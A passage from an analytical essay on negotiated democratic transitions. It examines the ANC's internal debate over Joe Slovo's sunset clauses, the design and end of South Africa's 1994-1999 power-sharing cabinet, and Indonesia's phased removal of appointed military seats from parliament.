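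It is less clear that the constitutions themselves hold redistribution down, because the two groups of countries already differed under dictatorship. In Albertus and Menaldo's analysis of when dictatorships end, a working legislature raised the rate of transition to democracy under an inherited constitution by 83%. A revolution in a country without such a legislature tripled the rate of transition to democracy under a new constitution. Many of the countries that redistributed more had therefore just been through an uprising, which can break up estates and frighten the rich regardless of the new constitution.

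Albertus and Menaldo open their book with South Africa, where inequality was higher after two decades of ANC government than at the end of apartheid, and Black South Africans earned on average a sixth of what white South Africans did. They trace this to the 1993 bargain. But the shared cabinet was to last only five years, and an elected assembly replaced the interim constitution in 1996, so clauses that had lapsed can't have held back land reform in 2010. Protection of property may have, as may fear of capital flight or the corruption of the new elite, which the book also describes. Their contrasting example is Sweden, which they say stayed fairly unequal until it shed the last of its old elite's rules in the mid to late twentieth century. Welfare states were growing all over Western Europe in those decades, so the timing alone is weak evidence that shedding those rules reduced inequality.

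None of these studies separates temporary guarantees from permanent ones. Five years in the cabinet for the old rulers and a permanent veto would both appear in the data as part of an inherited constitution. If the harm comes from vetoes that last longer than the danger, a sunset clause might avoid most of it, but nobody has tested that with cross-country data of this kind.

The cost of guarantees is also hard to judge because it is unclear what to compare it with. Democracies that write their own rules redistribute more than those that inherit them, but an opposition facing an undefeated army may have to choose between inherited rules and several more years of dictatorship. In *Gaming Democracy*, Albertus and Menaldo find no link between democracy and redistribution where the elite was strong. This suggests that the poor in those countries gained little money from the transition, but not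 that they lost any, and they did gain the vote.

In *Accountability Shock*, Guillermo Trejo, Lucía Tiscornia and Juan Albarracín argue that holding the old regime's agents to account prevents wars among criminal groups in new democracies. Trejo, a political scientist, discusses the work in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Guillermo Trejo on Accountability, Impunity, and the Fate of New Democracies* (2026). They focus on what happens when the violent part of an authoritarian state survives the transition. If they are right, some of the harm from an amnesty falls on people the dictatorship never touched, and negotiators who consider only the denial of justice to past victims will underestimate it.

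### When armies demand more

Armies vary a good deal in what they ask for. Thailand's generals in 2007 created an appointed senate and banned leading politicians. Paraguay's officers played only a minor part in the transition that ended in 1993 and mostly deferred to the ruling party. Self attributes the difference to whether the army has a party it can rely on. If that party is well organized enough to survive the transition and strong enough to win seats, the army can let it defend the military's budget and chain of command; otherwise the army writes those protections into the rules.

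To test this, Self scored transitions on 19 yes-or-no questions, such as whether officers designed the legislature, sat in the cabinet, barred candidates or annulled results. A statistical model combines the answers into an index from 0 to 1. Thailand in 2007 has the highest score and Paraguay one of the lowest, with Brazil and Indonesia in the middle. Self then compared the scores with the ruling party's organization (local offices, control over its own nominations, ties to social groups) and its strength in votes, seats and local government.

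Self describes the data as covering 525 transitions, but these come from four overlapping datasets that define military rule differently, so many are counted more than once. The tests use only the transitions toward competitive elections, which number between 52 and 76 in each dataset.

| What counts as military rule | Transitions to competition | Better-organized ruling party | Stronger ruling party |
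|---|---|---|---|
| Officers as a body control office or policy | 52 | Fewer limits, but not significant | Fewer limits, significant once controls are added |
| The leader was an active officer just before taking power | 67 | Fewer limits, significant | Fewer limits, significant |
| The military rules directly or indirectly | 66 | Fewer limits, significant only without controls | Fewer limits, significant only without controls |
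| The leader had ever been an officer | 76 | No relationship | Weak relationship |

Self expected the weak results in the last row, where the definition includes regimes such as Tunisia under Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, a retired general who ruled without much help from the army. The relationship was stronger in regimes where the officers ruled as a group, and it disappeared under personal rule. This fits the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove, because a finding of no relationship could count in its favor.

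The strictest dataset shows a modest difference. Limits on democracy were above average in 15 of 26 transitions with a weak or poorly organized ruling party, compared with 11 of 26 with a stronger one. Without a direct measure of trust, Self assumes that the army trusts the party it governed with. Self presents the result as a pattern and makes no claim about cause.

Even so, the pattern matters for oppositions, which often have to decide whether to let the old ruling party compete. Banning the party may be satisfying, but an army without one may want reserved seats and vetoes instead. In Uruguay in 1984, where the parties were strong, the officers negotiated a pact about their own prerogatives and did little to redesign the institutions. This advice is limited because Self studied only armies that had already decided to allow competition, and roughly half of military regimes never did. An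 army with a strong party may also decide not to hold a free election. In Burundi, the ruling party UPRONA helped sustain authoritarian rule through repeated coups.

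## Getting one's own side to agree, as the ANC did in 1992

The opposition in Fearon and Francois's model is a single player, but a real opposition has members who fought the old rulers for years, and many of them will see a guarantee as a reward for the people who jailed them. The ANC argued about this largely in public in late 1992, and enough of its documents survive to trace the policy from draft to draft.

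The multi-party CODESA talks had deadlocked in May. On 17 June attackers killed more than forty residents of the township of Boipatong. The ANC's executive blamed the government and unanimously broke off negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ANC Issues Demands for Resuming S. Africa Talks*. In August more than 90% of the workforce joined a general strike, and on 7 September soldiers of the Ciskei homeland shot ANC demonstrators dead at Bisho. Meanwhile, Cyril Ramaphosa of the ANC and Roelf Meyer of the ruling National Party negotiated terms for resuming talks. According to South African History Online's *Negotiating an end to the deadlock*, Nelson Mandela refused at the last minute to accept the terms unless the government also freed three men convicted of murder, and President F. W. de Klerk agreed within twenty minutes. On 26 September the two leaders signed the Record of Understanding,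 agreeing that an elected assembly would write the constitution, bound only by principles settled beforehand.

The ANC's leaders had just won several concessions when they asked their members to make one, which probably helped. But in October, as the Southern Africa Report (1992) noted, de Klerk was still demanding guarantees that could keep his party in government indefinitely.

### Slovo's proposal

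That month *African Communist*, the journal of the ANC's ally the South African Communist Party, published Joe Slovo's *Negotiations: What room for compromise?* (1992). Slovo chaired the party and had been chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing, so ANC members could hardly accuse him of being soft on apartheid. South African History Online reports that Mandela had already floated the paper's idea of sunset clauses in December 1991 and that the ANC's working committee had considered it two months later.

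He started from the balance of forces. The government could no longer rule in the old way, but the ANC was not dealing with a defeated enemy and had no realistic prospect of seizing power soon. It therefore had to compromise, and Slovo's test for a compromise was whether it would permanently block the way to non-racial democracy. Dixon (1992), in *Winning democracy in South Africa*, quotes the two most disputed proposals that he thought passed:

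- a "sunset" clause in the new constitution, making power-sharing compulsory for a fixed number of years, with cabinet seats in proportion to votes and procedures that would not paralyse the government;
- a restructuring of the civil service, police and army that respected existing contracts or paid people compensation for retiring.

Slovo also accepted that there would have to be an amnesty. He told Carlin (1992), in *ANC radical softens his line*, that power-sharing might last three to five years after the adoption of a new constitution, and that his motive was "purely selfish". Even with 70% of the vote, he said, the ANC would take office without taking control of the state, because the same officials, judges, soldiers and police would still be at work the day after the election. He thought most of them were racists by upbringing but not political, and that their main worry was their jobs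 and pensions. If the ANC settled that worry, the far right would find fewer recruits for sabotage.

The test is loose because almost any concession with an end date passes it, however damaging the concession is in the meantime and whether or not the end date is likely to hold.

### The case against him

Slovo's fiercest critic was Pallo Jordan, who ran the ANC's information department and sat on its executive and working committees. He set out his position that November in *The strategic debate in the ANC* (1992). In the passages that Dixon quotes, Jordan called the logic of Slovo's paper, and of the policy that grew out of it, "a fundamental departure" from the movement's aims. He argued that the ANC had treated negotiation as one means among several and relied on the oppressed masses to free the country, but that its leaders were now making negotiation the main strategy and seeking common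 ground with the enemy at any price.

He also objected to a compulsory coalition. According to We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause*, he argued to the executive that the ANC might choose to form a coalition, but that a constitution forcing it to do so would deny South Africans self-determination from the start.

Jordan was most alarmed about the security forces. He wrote that by protecting their jobs, the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre", because armed men loyal to the old order would remain inside the new state as "fifth columnists". He argued that every repressive force democrats had coddled had taken courage from their leniency. That claim is too sweeping, since South Korea later punished generals who had left power from a strong position. But his warning about South Africa was hard to dismiss, because on 16 November 1992 a judge, Richard Goldstone, disclosed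 that military intelligence had been running covert operations to discredit the ANC two years after its legalization.

This objection seems stronger against the job guarantees than against the shared cabinet, because a colonel who keeps his post still commands his men and can use them to stop the rest of the bargain from ending.

Hamill's *The SACP since 1990* shows that communists took both sides in the quarrel. Two of them, Harry Gwala and Blade Nzimande, feared a capitulation that would leave an ANC government too weak to act. Winnie Mandela, who was not a communist, also opposed the plan. Early in 1993, at the ANC veteran Helen Joseph's burial in Soweto, she attacked a deal "between the elite of the oppressed and the oppressors", and The Independent reported that the more militant mourners responded. According to its archive summary, the trade unionist Sam Shilowa's paper *Negotiations*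 replied to Slovo by arguing against compromises made for the government's sake.

Slovo's defenders called all this posturing. Jeremy Cronin, another leading communist, said the critics offered no realistic alternative, and Hamill agrees. That is a little unfair, because the critics did propose keeping up strikes, protests and foreign pressure until the government surrendered in negotiations. Some in the alliance wanted to go further and copy the crowds that had brought down East Germany's government, the so-called Leipzig option. Cronin himself had written in *The Boat, the Tap and the Leipzig Way* that the alliance was following several conflicting approaches and had worked out none of them fully.

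### Slovo's answer

Slovo replied in late November in an interview with the weekly *New Nation*, which Dixon reprints in abridged form. He said that critics had distorted the paper and that he rejected permanent power-sharing unconditionally. The ANC had already accepted a government of national unity while an elected assembly wrote the constitution, and he wanted only to extend it for a time. The parties would not share power equally, since seats would depend on votes and the majority party would set the direction. Minority parties would be unable to paralyse the cabinet.

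He then answered the charge that he had treated the balance of forces as fixed. A serious movement always works to improve its position, he said, but nobody could promise that the ANC's would be better in two years. The economy was getting worse, people might not keep turning out for protests, and a new government would inherit whatever was left. If the ANC was negotiating to reach an agreement, it had to bargain from the strength it had.

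Slovo and Jordan agreed that the security forces were a danger. Slovo expected a period of "dual power" in which the old institutions would have "enormous potential for destabilisation". He concluded that the ANC could not yet break these institutions and should try to split them, separating people who wanted a pension from the hard right. He admitted that minority parties might use their cabinet seats for sabotage and that relying on co-option alone would be foolhardy. A mobilized public would have to contain the remaining threat. This is probably the weakest part of his case, because he had just given declining mobilization as a reason to settle soon.

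### From the paper to the policy

By then the proposal was already becoming policy. The ANC's *National Working Committee Documents* (1992) include a draft that was before the committee on 27 October. The drafters wrote that "neither side has been defeated", that neither could force a complete surrender, and that for the foreseeable future the movement's actions could shift the balance only tactically.

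The version of the ANC's *Negotiations* (1992), subtitled "A Strategic Perspective", that the committee adopted on 18 November contained none of the three statements. It described relations with the National Party as conflict first and "constructive interaction" second. It also said a democratic government would restructure the civil service and the security forces, with affirmative action. The executive revised the text again and adopted the final version on 25 November.

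| Text | Sharing after the final constitution | End date | Limit on losing parties | Amnesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovo, October | Compulsory | Fixed, perhaps three to five years | Cannot paralyse the cabinet | Yes |
| Draft, 27 October | ANC may need to consider it | None | None | General |
| Working committee, 18 November | ANC may need to consider it | None | Cannot paralyse the government | General |
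| Executive, 25 November | ANC may need to consider it | None, but must not delay majority rule | Cannot paralyse the government | General, "based on disclosure and justice" |

The executive set out three options. The ANC could return to armed struggle to seize power, which its national conference had already judged neither preferable nor viable. It could use mass action and foreign pressure until the government negotiated its own surrender, which was more or less the critics' position. Or it could negotiate now, with mass action in support, and use each phase of the transition to shift the balance of power further in its favour. The executive chose the third option because it believed that waiting for a surrender would do the country great harm and that the government could delay endlessly while it entrenched itself.

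In Section 7 of the text, the executive wrote that the balance of forces might still require a government of national unity after the new constitution was adopted, to keep the country stable and to commit all parties to dismantling apartheid. It called such an arrangement "fundamentally different" from power-sharing that gave minority parties entrenched vetoes.

This document does not use the phrase "sunset clause" or specify a number of years, and it drops the word "compulsory", although people remember it as the one in which the ANC accepted Slovo's sunset clause. The critics had won much of the wording they wanted and a condition on the amnesty. The document also restored Slovo's rule against paralysis, which was missing from the October draft.

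Three months later, at its meeting of 16–18 February, the ANC's executive set an end date. According to the minutes (ANC 1993), it resolved that the shared government would continue in the same form after the new constitution was adopted and would end at the first election under it, no later than five years after the election of the constituent assembly. Every party with at least 5% of the assembly's seats would be in the cabinet.

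This limit was tighter than Slovo's. He had wanted three to five years of power-sharing on top of the time it took to write the constitution. In November, political scientists quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ANC Offers Power Sharing To Speed S. Africa Transition* had warned that writing it could take three years or more, which would extend power-sharing to between seven and ten years. Because the executive counted its limit from the first election, the National Party could not stay in the cabinet longer by delaying the drafting.

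The rule against paralysis had an exception. To use certain powers, still to be negotiated, the president would need the support of two-thirds of the cabinet if the other parties disagreed, so more than a third of the ministers could block him. The executive required its negotiators to get a detailed mandate, with the regions represented, before agreeing on these powers.

In the same resolution, the executive rejected the National Party's "power sharing proposal", whether permanent or for a fixed period. The shared cabinet was power-sharing in the ordinary sense, but the ANC insisted that it differed from the National Party's proposal. The term mattered to members who had heard de Klerk use it for an arrangement with no end date.

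### What brought people round

Tom Lodge, a political scientist in Johannesburg, told The Christian Science Monitor that the ANC had finally accepted that a longer transition would hurt it and wanted to win an election soon. The executive's reasons for choosing its third option support his account.

An argument from Albie Sachs seems to have helped inside the executive by giving critics something to vote for besides a concession. According to We the People SA, Slovo and Jordan had again disagreed and the meeting looked deadlocked when Sachs asked members to see the shared cabinet as an opportunity. He argued that De Klerk and his ministers would be easier to control inside the government than outside it "creating mayhem", and that the ANC could ask voters for a mandate to rebuild the country at the same time. We the People SA places this debate in July and August 1993, but it fits the February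 meeting better, since the resolution passed there already includes the phrase "Government of National Unity and Reconstruction".

The leadership also used procedure and discipline. The ANC minutes show that the executive put Jordan on the five-person group that wrote the final resolution, alongside Slovo and Cronin. Mandela reminded members who had disagreed in public that the government of national unity was now policy, and passed on the senior officials' view that Gwala should give up his regional chairmanship. The vote was unanimous after three days of often heated debate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Historic Compromise for South Africa*. Some eighty leaders had agreed, but the minutes note that the organization had failed to take its membership along, which was close to Winnie Mandela's complaint.

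The public row also affected the National Party. Hamill credits Slovo's article with strengthening the ministers around Meyer, who wanted a deal with the ANC, against colleagues who hoped to beat it with an alliance of smaller parties. But those ministers could also read Slovo telling his comrades that the concession was temporary and that power would be theirs. An opposition that argues in public can't easily hide from the government how it plans to use the end date. The National Party accepted anyway, perhaps because it had few better options.

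### The forecasts

Both camps made predictions definite enough to check.

- Slovo expected an election by the end of 1993, which came in April 1994, and an ANC majority that at first held office without controlling the state. He predicted that job security would detach most officials and soldiers from the hard right, and that sharing would leave the road to full majority rule open.
- Jordan expected the protected police and army to take courage and endanger the new democracy from within. He also expected the search for common ground to draw the ANC away from mass struggle.
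- Gwala and Nzimande expected the terms to cripple an ANC government.
- Winnie Mandela expected the gains to go to a small elite.
- The ANC's planners allowed no more than two years for everything up to the phasing in of the new constitution.

De Klerk settled the question of a minority veto early. In November 1993, as Dixon reported in *South Africa's interim constitution passed*, he dropped his demand that minority parties be able to block cabinet decisions. It is harder to judge from events who was right about the security forces. If the army stayed in its barracks, Slovo could credit the guarantees, but Jordan could answer that they also left the police staffed by the people who had run it under apartheid.

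## Writing a share of government that ends on a set date

Mandela and de Klerk signed the *Record of Understanding Between ANC and Government* (PA-X peace-process database, 1992) in September 1992. Its one line on power-sharing provides for an "interim/transitional government of national unity" but leaves the government's membership, voting rule and end date for later. Negotiators took almost fourteen months to agree on these terms.

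The National Party first wanted a collegiate presidency, held jointly by several leaders. By March 1993, according to South African History Online, it had retreated to a rotating prime minister under a ceremonial president. The Independent's *Mandela agrees to postponement of majority rule* had by then reported a secret deal for a five-year coalition. On 28 October the government and the ANC finished a joint draft, archived as We the People SA's *Government of National Unity* (1993), which already had most of the final numbers. In December the people giving up power enacted the terms themselves, when the apartheid-era parliament passed the interim constitution by 247 votes to 45 (Peace Accords Matrix, *Interim Constitution Accord*).

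### Who gets a post

The October draft set its thresholds at 20% and 5% of the National Assembly. The South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa Act 200 of 1993* (1993) expressed these as seats. A party with at least 80 of the 400 seats could name an executive deputy president, and one with at least 20 could claim a proportional share of up to 27 ministries.

To divide the ministries, officials added up the seats of the parties that had chosen to join, divided the total by the number of ministries plus one, and dropped everything after the second decimal place. The result was the number of seats a party needed for each ministry. Each party got one ministry for every full multiple of that number it held, and any remaining ministries went to the parties with the largest remainders.

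Three parties passed the 20-seat threshold in April 1994. The third was the Inkatha Freedom Party, Mangosuthu Buthelezi's Zulu-based party, which had agreed to take part only a week before the vote. The quota for each ministry was (252 + 82 + 43) / (27 + 1), or 13.46 seats.

| Party | Seats | Seats divided by 13.46 | Ministries | Among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 252 | 18.72 | 18 | Defence, police, justice, foreign affairs |
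| National Party | 82 | 6.09 | 6 | Finance, agriculture, minerals and energy, constitutional development |
| Inkatha | 43 | 3.19 | 3 | Home affairs, prisons |

The whole numbers add up to 27, so the ANC got no extra ministry for its large remainder. Four smaller parties, with 23 seats in total, got no ministries.

The National Party won 82 seats, two more than the 80 that entitled a party to name a deputy president. With 79 it could still have put de Klerk in the post, because the drafters had added that if fewer than two parties reached 80 seats, the two largest would each name a deputy president. The threshold therefore mattered only to a third party hoping for a deputy president of its own.

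### Who decides

The voting rule in cabinet was harder to settle. The October draft provided for consensus and, failing that, an "increased majority to be determined", perhaps with a different figure for finance and state security. The government wanted two-thirds and the ANC a simple majority. The Independent reported that the difference mattered so much because most people expected the ANC to win more than half of the vote but less than two-thirds.

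The Constitutional Court Trust's *The Multiparty Negotiating Process (1993)* dates the agreement to 16 November, when Mandela, de Klerk and their chief negotiators settled six issues in what became known as the "six pack deal". Cabinet would have no veto, and the unity government would last five years. The Independent reported that the two sides had not agreed on the decision rule by noon on the last day of talks, so the meeting may have settled the principle and left the wording open.

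The final clause did not specify a majority for cabinet decisions. The cabinet was to work in a "consensus-seeking spirit" while also considering "the need for effective government". We the People SA summarizes this as majority rule with some attempt at consensus, which is how most people understood it.

De Klerk probably gave up less here than it seemed. The cabinet's 30 members were the president, two deputy presidents and 27 ministers. The ANC held exactly two-thirds of the seats, with 20 members (Mandela, his deputy Thabo Mbeki and 18 ministers). If every member had one vote, the ANC could have met the government's own threshold alone. Nobody could have known that in 1993, and with one minister fewer the ANC would have needed a partner.

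The protections that did bind Mandela were in less conspicuous wording. If the constitution required him to act "in consultation with" someone, he needed that person's agreement, but if it said "after consultation with", he only had to listen seriously and in good faith. He decided which ministries each party got after consultation with the party leaders, so his decision stood even if they disagreed. But each leader made the final decision on which of the party's own members would fill its posts. The ANC could therefore keep the National Party out of defence and the police, but it couldn't choose which National Party members filled the party's six places.

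The drafters also provided that if a party declined to serve, officials would leave its seats out of the calculation and divide the ministries among the remaining parties. Without the National Party, the formula gives the ANC 23 of the 27 posts and Inkatha 4. The National Party could leave at any time, but its departure would not bring down the government.

### Making the date hold

The interim constitution promised power-sharing for five years, but the elected assembly was supposed to replace that constitution within two years. The ANC might keep every clause of the interim text and then leave power-sharing out of the next one.

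The negotiators dealt with this through the constitutional principles, a list in a schedule to the interim constitution that the final constitution had to satisfy. Principle XXXII required the national executive to keep substantially the same composition and procedures until 30 April 1999. Principle XXXIII ruled out a national election before that date unless Parliament passed a vote of no confidence in the cabinet, so the ANC could not call an early election whenever it chose. Another clause forbade any amendment to the principles, and the new Constitutional Court had to certify that the final text complied with them.

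A calendar date such as 30 April 1999 is also better drafting than a number of years, because parties cannot dispute when it falls. In the October draft the five years ran from the election, while in the interim constitution the president's term ran from the first sitting of the Assembly, so parties could have argued over which day the five years began.

The National Party might still have won a later end date if it had been able to hold up the final constitution until it got one. The ANC fell just short of the two-thirds majority, 327 votes, that it needed to pass the text alone. According to South African History Online, it had 312 members in the Constitutional Assembly, a joint sitting of both houses of Parliament, and the other parties had 178. But the ANC could have got the missing 15 votes from two small parties, the Democratic Party and the Pan Africanist Congress, which had exactly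 15 between them. If that had failed, the deadlock procedure led to a referendum and then, if necessary, to a newly elected assembly that could adopt a text by 60%. The National Party could cause delay, but delay favoured the ANC, which already held 63.7% of the seats.

The Constitutional Court refused to certify the first text, although more than two-thirds of the assembly had voted for it, according to the summary of *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa 1996* (1996). The judges objected, among other things, that the assembly had made the constitution too easy to amend and had given the provinces substantially less power than they had before. The assembly rewrote these parts, and the court approved the new version in December 1996. This is some evidence against Geddes's view that nothing enforces a pact after the handover, though the ANC gave up fairly little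 by complying.

Sources disagree about when the arrangement ended. Peace Accords Matrix puts the end of power-sharing in 1996, while the ANC's *South African Government of National Unity (GNU)* gives both February 1997, when the final constitution took effect, and 1999. The South African Government's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996) ordinarily lets the president pick the cabinet, but item 9 of Schedule 6 replaces those rules until 30 April 1999 with an annexure that repeats the old formula almost word for word. Sharing was therefore legally compulsory until then, whether or not a party used its right to take part.

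The provinces had their own version, with a threshold of 10% of seats and no fixed end date. It lasted until a new premier took office after the next provincial election or the province enacted its own constitution, whichever came first. In the Western Cape, where the National Party had won a majority, the rule guaranteed the ANC a share of the provincial government.

### Jobs and pensions

Slovo had argued that most officials cared more about their jobs and pensions than about who governed, and the new constitution protected both in detail. State employees, including police officers and soldiers, would remain employed. The government could not reduce their pensionable salaries. If it changed the pension laws, it had to maintain the real value of benefits already earned. It also could not change a public servant's retirement age without that person's consent.

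The protection was narrower than is often assumed. Employment continued "subject to" the constitution and other laws, and a separate section required the government to merge and reorganize the old departments as soon as possible. An official might therefore keep a salary but lose a department. The drafters also expected the outgoing government to promote its friends, so a commission led by a judge could reverse any improper contract, appointment or promotion made between 27 April 1993, a year before the election, and 30 September 1994.

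The salary rule was expensive because the new government had to combine the central administration with those of the former homelands, the territories that apartheid governments had set aside for Black South Africans. It couldn't cut anyone's pensionable pay, so it could align the pay scales of existing staff only by raising the lower ones. Newcomers also had to find places in a service whose existing members had a right to stay. From 1996 the government offered voluntary severance packages, much as Slovo had suggested, but the people most likely to accept such offers are often those who can easily find work elsewhere.

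None of these clauses had a sunset date, but part of the protection ended early. The 1996 constitution kept the right to continued employment only until Parliament amended or repealed it by ordinary law, and its list of surviving clauses omitted the one that prevented salary cuts. Officials still had their contracts and a constitutional right to fair labour practices, but the specific protection against salary cuts ended in February 1997, more than two years before the right to cabinet seats expired.

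### Two years in office together

De Klerk became second deputy president, alongside Mbeki. Peace Accords Matrix counts him among his party's six ministers, but the formula gave the party six ministries in addition to his post. Derek Keys stayed on as finance minister, which reassured investors, and Roelf Meyer was minister of constitutional development while the assembly wrote the new constitution. Buthelezi became minister of home affairs.

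When Keys resigned in 1994, Mandela wanted to replace him with Chris Liebenberg, a banker who belonged to no party and had no seat in Parliament. The constitution didn't allow this, so Parliament amended it to permit one minister who was not a member. The South African Government's amended text required the president to make this appointment "in consultation with" the deputy presidents and party leaders, but let the president end it "after consultation" with them. De Klerk could therefore block the appointment but not the dismissal.

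The two leaders had to settle other quarrels themselves. In January 1995 Mandela attacked de Klerk in cabinet over indemnities that some 3,500 police officers had sought shortly before the election. De Klerk considered taking his party out of the government, but the two men met and reconciled. No clause gave either of them a way to force a settlement. Both still wanted the arrangement to work, which helped, but this was less true a year later.

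The assembly adopted the final constitution on 8 May 1996. The National Party voted for it and then announced that it would leave the cabinet at the end of June. By the ANC's account, de Klerk's most important reason was that the new constitution did not provide for joint decision-making after 1999. He also complained that his party had little influence on policy. On 3 June he told Parliament that staying would mean detention on "a kind of political death row", because democracy needed a strong opposition and his party could not be one from inside the government.

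He had a point about the rules, which required ministers to carry out cabinet policy and made all cabinet members collectively answerable for it. The National Party shared the blame for decisions it could not block, while smaller parties outside the cabinet were free to attack those decisions.

The party was divided over leaving the government. HuffPost's *The Malherbe Paper* describes an internal document from the last days of the constitutional talks. The document listed gains such as the Constitutional Court and a strong role for opposition parties, and warned that refusing to support the draft would end any remaining chance of concessions on land reform. Meyer recalled that some in the party had always wanted to disrupt the process and had pressed de Klerk to leave the government.

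The National Party gave up its guaranteed jobs in government nearly three years early, although O'Donnell and Schmitter had expected pacts among parties to last because politicians would want to keep such jobs. A cabinet seat without a veto was apparently worth having while the party was helping to write the constitution, but worth much less afterwards, when its politicians had to find voters for the next election. Inkatha, which had its own province to run, stayed. Mbeki kept it in his cabinet after the 1999 election, when he no longer had to, so the country had something like the voluntary coalition that Jordan had preferred.

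### Why nobody fought the deadline

An old elite that knows the end date years ahead might be tempted to use force before it arrives, if that is the day it loses its means of fighting. This did not happen in South Africa in April 1999, but the case is a weaker test than it appears. The party that had run apartheid had already left the cabinet, so on 30 April it lost a right it had stopped using. A more useful question is why nobody with guns tried to reverse the transition at any time between 1994 and 1999.

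The army's position is probably the most important part of the answer. The South African Defence Force and the ANC's armed wing began formal talks in April 1993, a year before the election, and became part of a new force at midnight on 26 April 1994. Its first chief was Georg Meiring, who had sat on the government's side in those talks. Siphiwe Nyanda, from the ANC's side, succeeded him in 1998. Because the old officers did not lose control of the army on any single day, they had no deadline by which to act.

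Those who used force did so at the beginning. In March 1994 far-right groups tried and failed to save the ruler of the Bophuthatswana homeland, and just before the election bombers carried out more than a dozen attacks. They had no army supporting them, and they presumably saw the election, with good reason, as their last chance.

Protection of property may explain why wealthy people didn't finance a revolt. The protection had no end date, so owners lost nothing in 1999. But this explanation applies more to businesspeople than to soldiers, and property protection alone wouldn't have stopped a colonel who feared for his command.

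The provinces mattered most to Inkatha, whose supporters had fought the ANC for years in what became KwaZulu-Natal. In 1994 Inkatha won that province and the National Party won the Western Cape. The constitutional principles limited how far the final constitution could reduce provincial powers. A party can accept losing a national ministry more easily if it still controls a provincial budget, but this probably didn't sway many army officers.

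The last explanation is that the old rulers expected to do well in later elections. The National Party left the cabinet in 1996 because it hoped to grow in opposition. Instead, its share of the vote fell from 20% to about 7% in 1999, when it ran under a new name. The explanation depends on what its leaders believed in 1996, when they still had connections in the security forces and chose to campaign. By the time the 1999 result showed they were mistaken, they had very little capacity left to fight.

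South Africa had all of these conditions at once, so its case alone can't show which ones another country could do without. The army's gradual merger seems the hardest to replace, because it affected whether anyone could seize power, while the other conditions mainly affected who would want to.

### Who kept the economy

Critics on the left have argued that the end date applied to the old elite's share of government, when its economic power mattered more. Neville Alexander, a socialist who had spent ten years in prison on Robben Island, argued in *An Ordinary Country* (2002) that the state had changed hands while the ownership of land, mines and factories had not. In *Elite Transition* (2000), the political economist Patrick Bond described a bargain between ANC leaders and big business, in which the ANC accepted the old government's debts, an independent central bank and a loan from the International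 Monetary Fund before the country's first national election open to all races.

South Africa's interim constitution protected property as a fundamental right and made the Reserve Bank independent, and Principle XXIX required the final constitution to keep the bank independent. Neither protection had an end date. The National Party's last claim to a ministry would expire in 1999 without further action, but bringing the central bank under the government would have required a constitutional amendment.

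The property clause was less of an obstacle than critics sometimes suggest. The state could expropriate land for public purposes if it paid compensation that a court considered just and equitable. Market value was only one factor the court had to weigh, along with how the owner had acquired the land and was using it. People who had lost land under racial laws could claim it back. The 1996 constitution went further and counted land reform as a matter of public interest. Although the constitution allowed the government to move faster and pay less, it chose to buy farms mostly from willing sellers at around the market price. The ANC had promised in 1994 to redistribute 30% of farmland within five years, but by 1999 it had redistributed about 1%.

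The timing of economic policy also counts against blaming the shared cabinet. In June 1996, the month the National Party was leaving, an ANC finance minister launched the Growth, Employment and Redistribution programme, which included trade liberalization and privatization. The ANC kept it after its partners had gone. Bond could reply that this is his complaint, since ANC leaders who had been persuaded, or who feared that investors would leave, needed no National Party minister to hold them back. That seems right about where the pressure came from, but it also means that a shorter power-sharing period, or none, would probably have changed economic policy very little.

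Defenders of the settlement usually add, as Slovo did in 1992, that the alternative was a longer war in a shrinking economy. This is a good argument for making concessions to owners in 1993, but a less convincing reason for the slow pace of land reform in 1998, when the army had a new command and the government had a large majority.

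## Reserving seats for the army and taking them away

South Africa guaranteed cabinet seats to political parties. In Indonesia and Myanmar, the army was a large part of the old elite, and its guarantee was a block of unelected seats in parliament. Indonesia's officers gave up their last seats in 2004, five years before the final deadline. Myanmar's officers used their seats to vote down every plan to remove the army from parliament, and in 2021 the army arrested the elected government.

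### Indonesia's dual function

General Suharto took power in the 1960s and ruled until 1998. Under him the armed forces claimed a "dual function", to defend the country and to help govern it. Serving officers became governors, district heads and senior officials, and they came to see such careers as a guaranteed benefit of the profession, according to *The Politics of Military Reform in Post-Suharto Indonesia* (Mietzner 2006). The army also supported Golkar, the ruling party. The army's territorial commands, a network of units reaching from the capital down to the villages, watched local politics and raised money from local business.

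Soldiers did not vote in elections, and the regime justified their appointed seats in the House of Representatives partly as compensation. The number of appointed seats rose and then fell.

| Election | Seats in the House | Appointed officers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, 1977, 1982 | 460 | 75 | 16% |
| 1987, 1992 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 1997 | 500 | 75 | 15% |
| 1999 | 500 | 38 | 8% |
| 2004 | 550 | 0 | 0% |

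Members of the House also sat in the People's Consultative Assembly, a larger body that chose the president and could amend the constitution. The officers' votes there mattered more than their votes on ordinary laws.

### From 75 seats to none

Suharto resigned in May 1998 amid an economic collapse and student protests. The armed forces commander, Wiranto, and his political chief, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, had helped persuade him to go and hand power to his deputy, B. J. Habibie. Habibie needed the army to stabilize his government, and the officers needed a president who would leave them alone. They agreed that the army would support him and accept free elections, and that it would write its own reform programme.

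In November 1998 the army barred serving officers from holding civilian posts. It also agreed to cut its House seats from 75 to 38 and to take only 10% of the seats in local legislatures. The Australian Army Research Centre credits Yudhoyono with brokering the deal on seats. Law 4 of 1999 then set the House at 462 elected and 38 appointed members.

The army's 38 members appear to have voted on the next two presidents, although International IDEA's *Legislative size (voting members)* says they could not vote. In October 1999 the Assembly elected Abdurrahman Wahid president over Megawati Sukarnoputri by 373 votes to 313. Mietzner reports that the army's leaders, having negotiated with Wahid, instructed their members to vote for him. If all 38 did so, they decided the result, because Megawati would have won by 351 to 335 had they voted for her instead. In July 2001 the same bloc voted with most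 of the parties to remove Wahid and install Megawati. International IDEA may have confused the officers in parliament with ordinary soldiers, who had no vote in elections.

The army began to negotiate its exit from parliament in February 2000. Its commander, Admiral Widodo, told the Assembly's committee on constitutional amendments that the officers would leave the House in 2004 but wanted to stay in the Assembly (*TNI to quit House, but not Assembly*, The Jakarta Post, 2000). In August the Assembly largely agreed, setting the officers' departure from the House for 2004 and from the Assembly for 2009 "at the latest". Cole (2000), in *Indonesia*, called this a deal to avoid a coup. Mietzner's account suggests a more ordinary motive, since Wahid was losing his civilian allies that summer and wanted the army's support.

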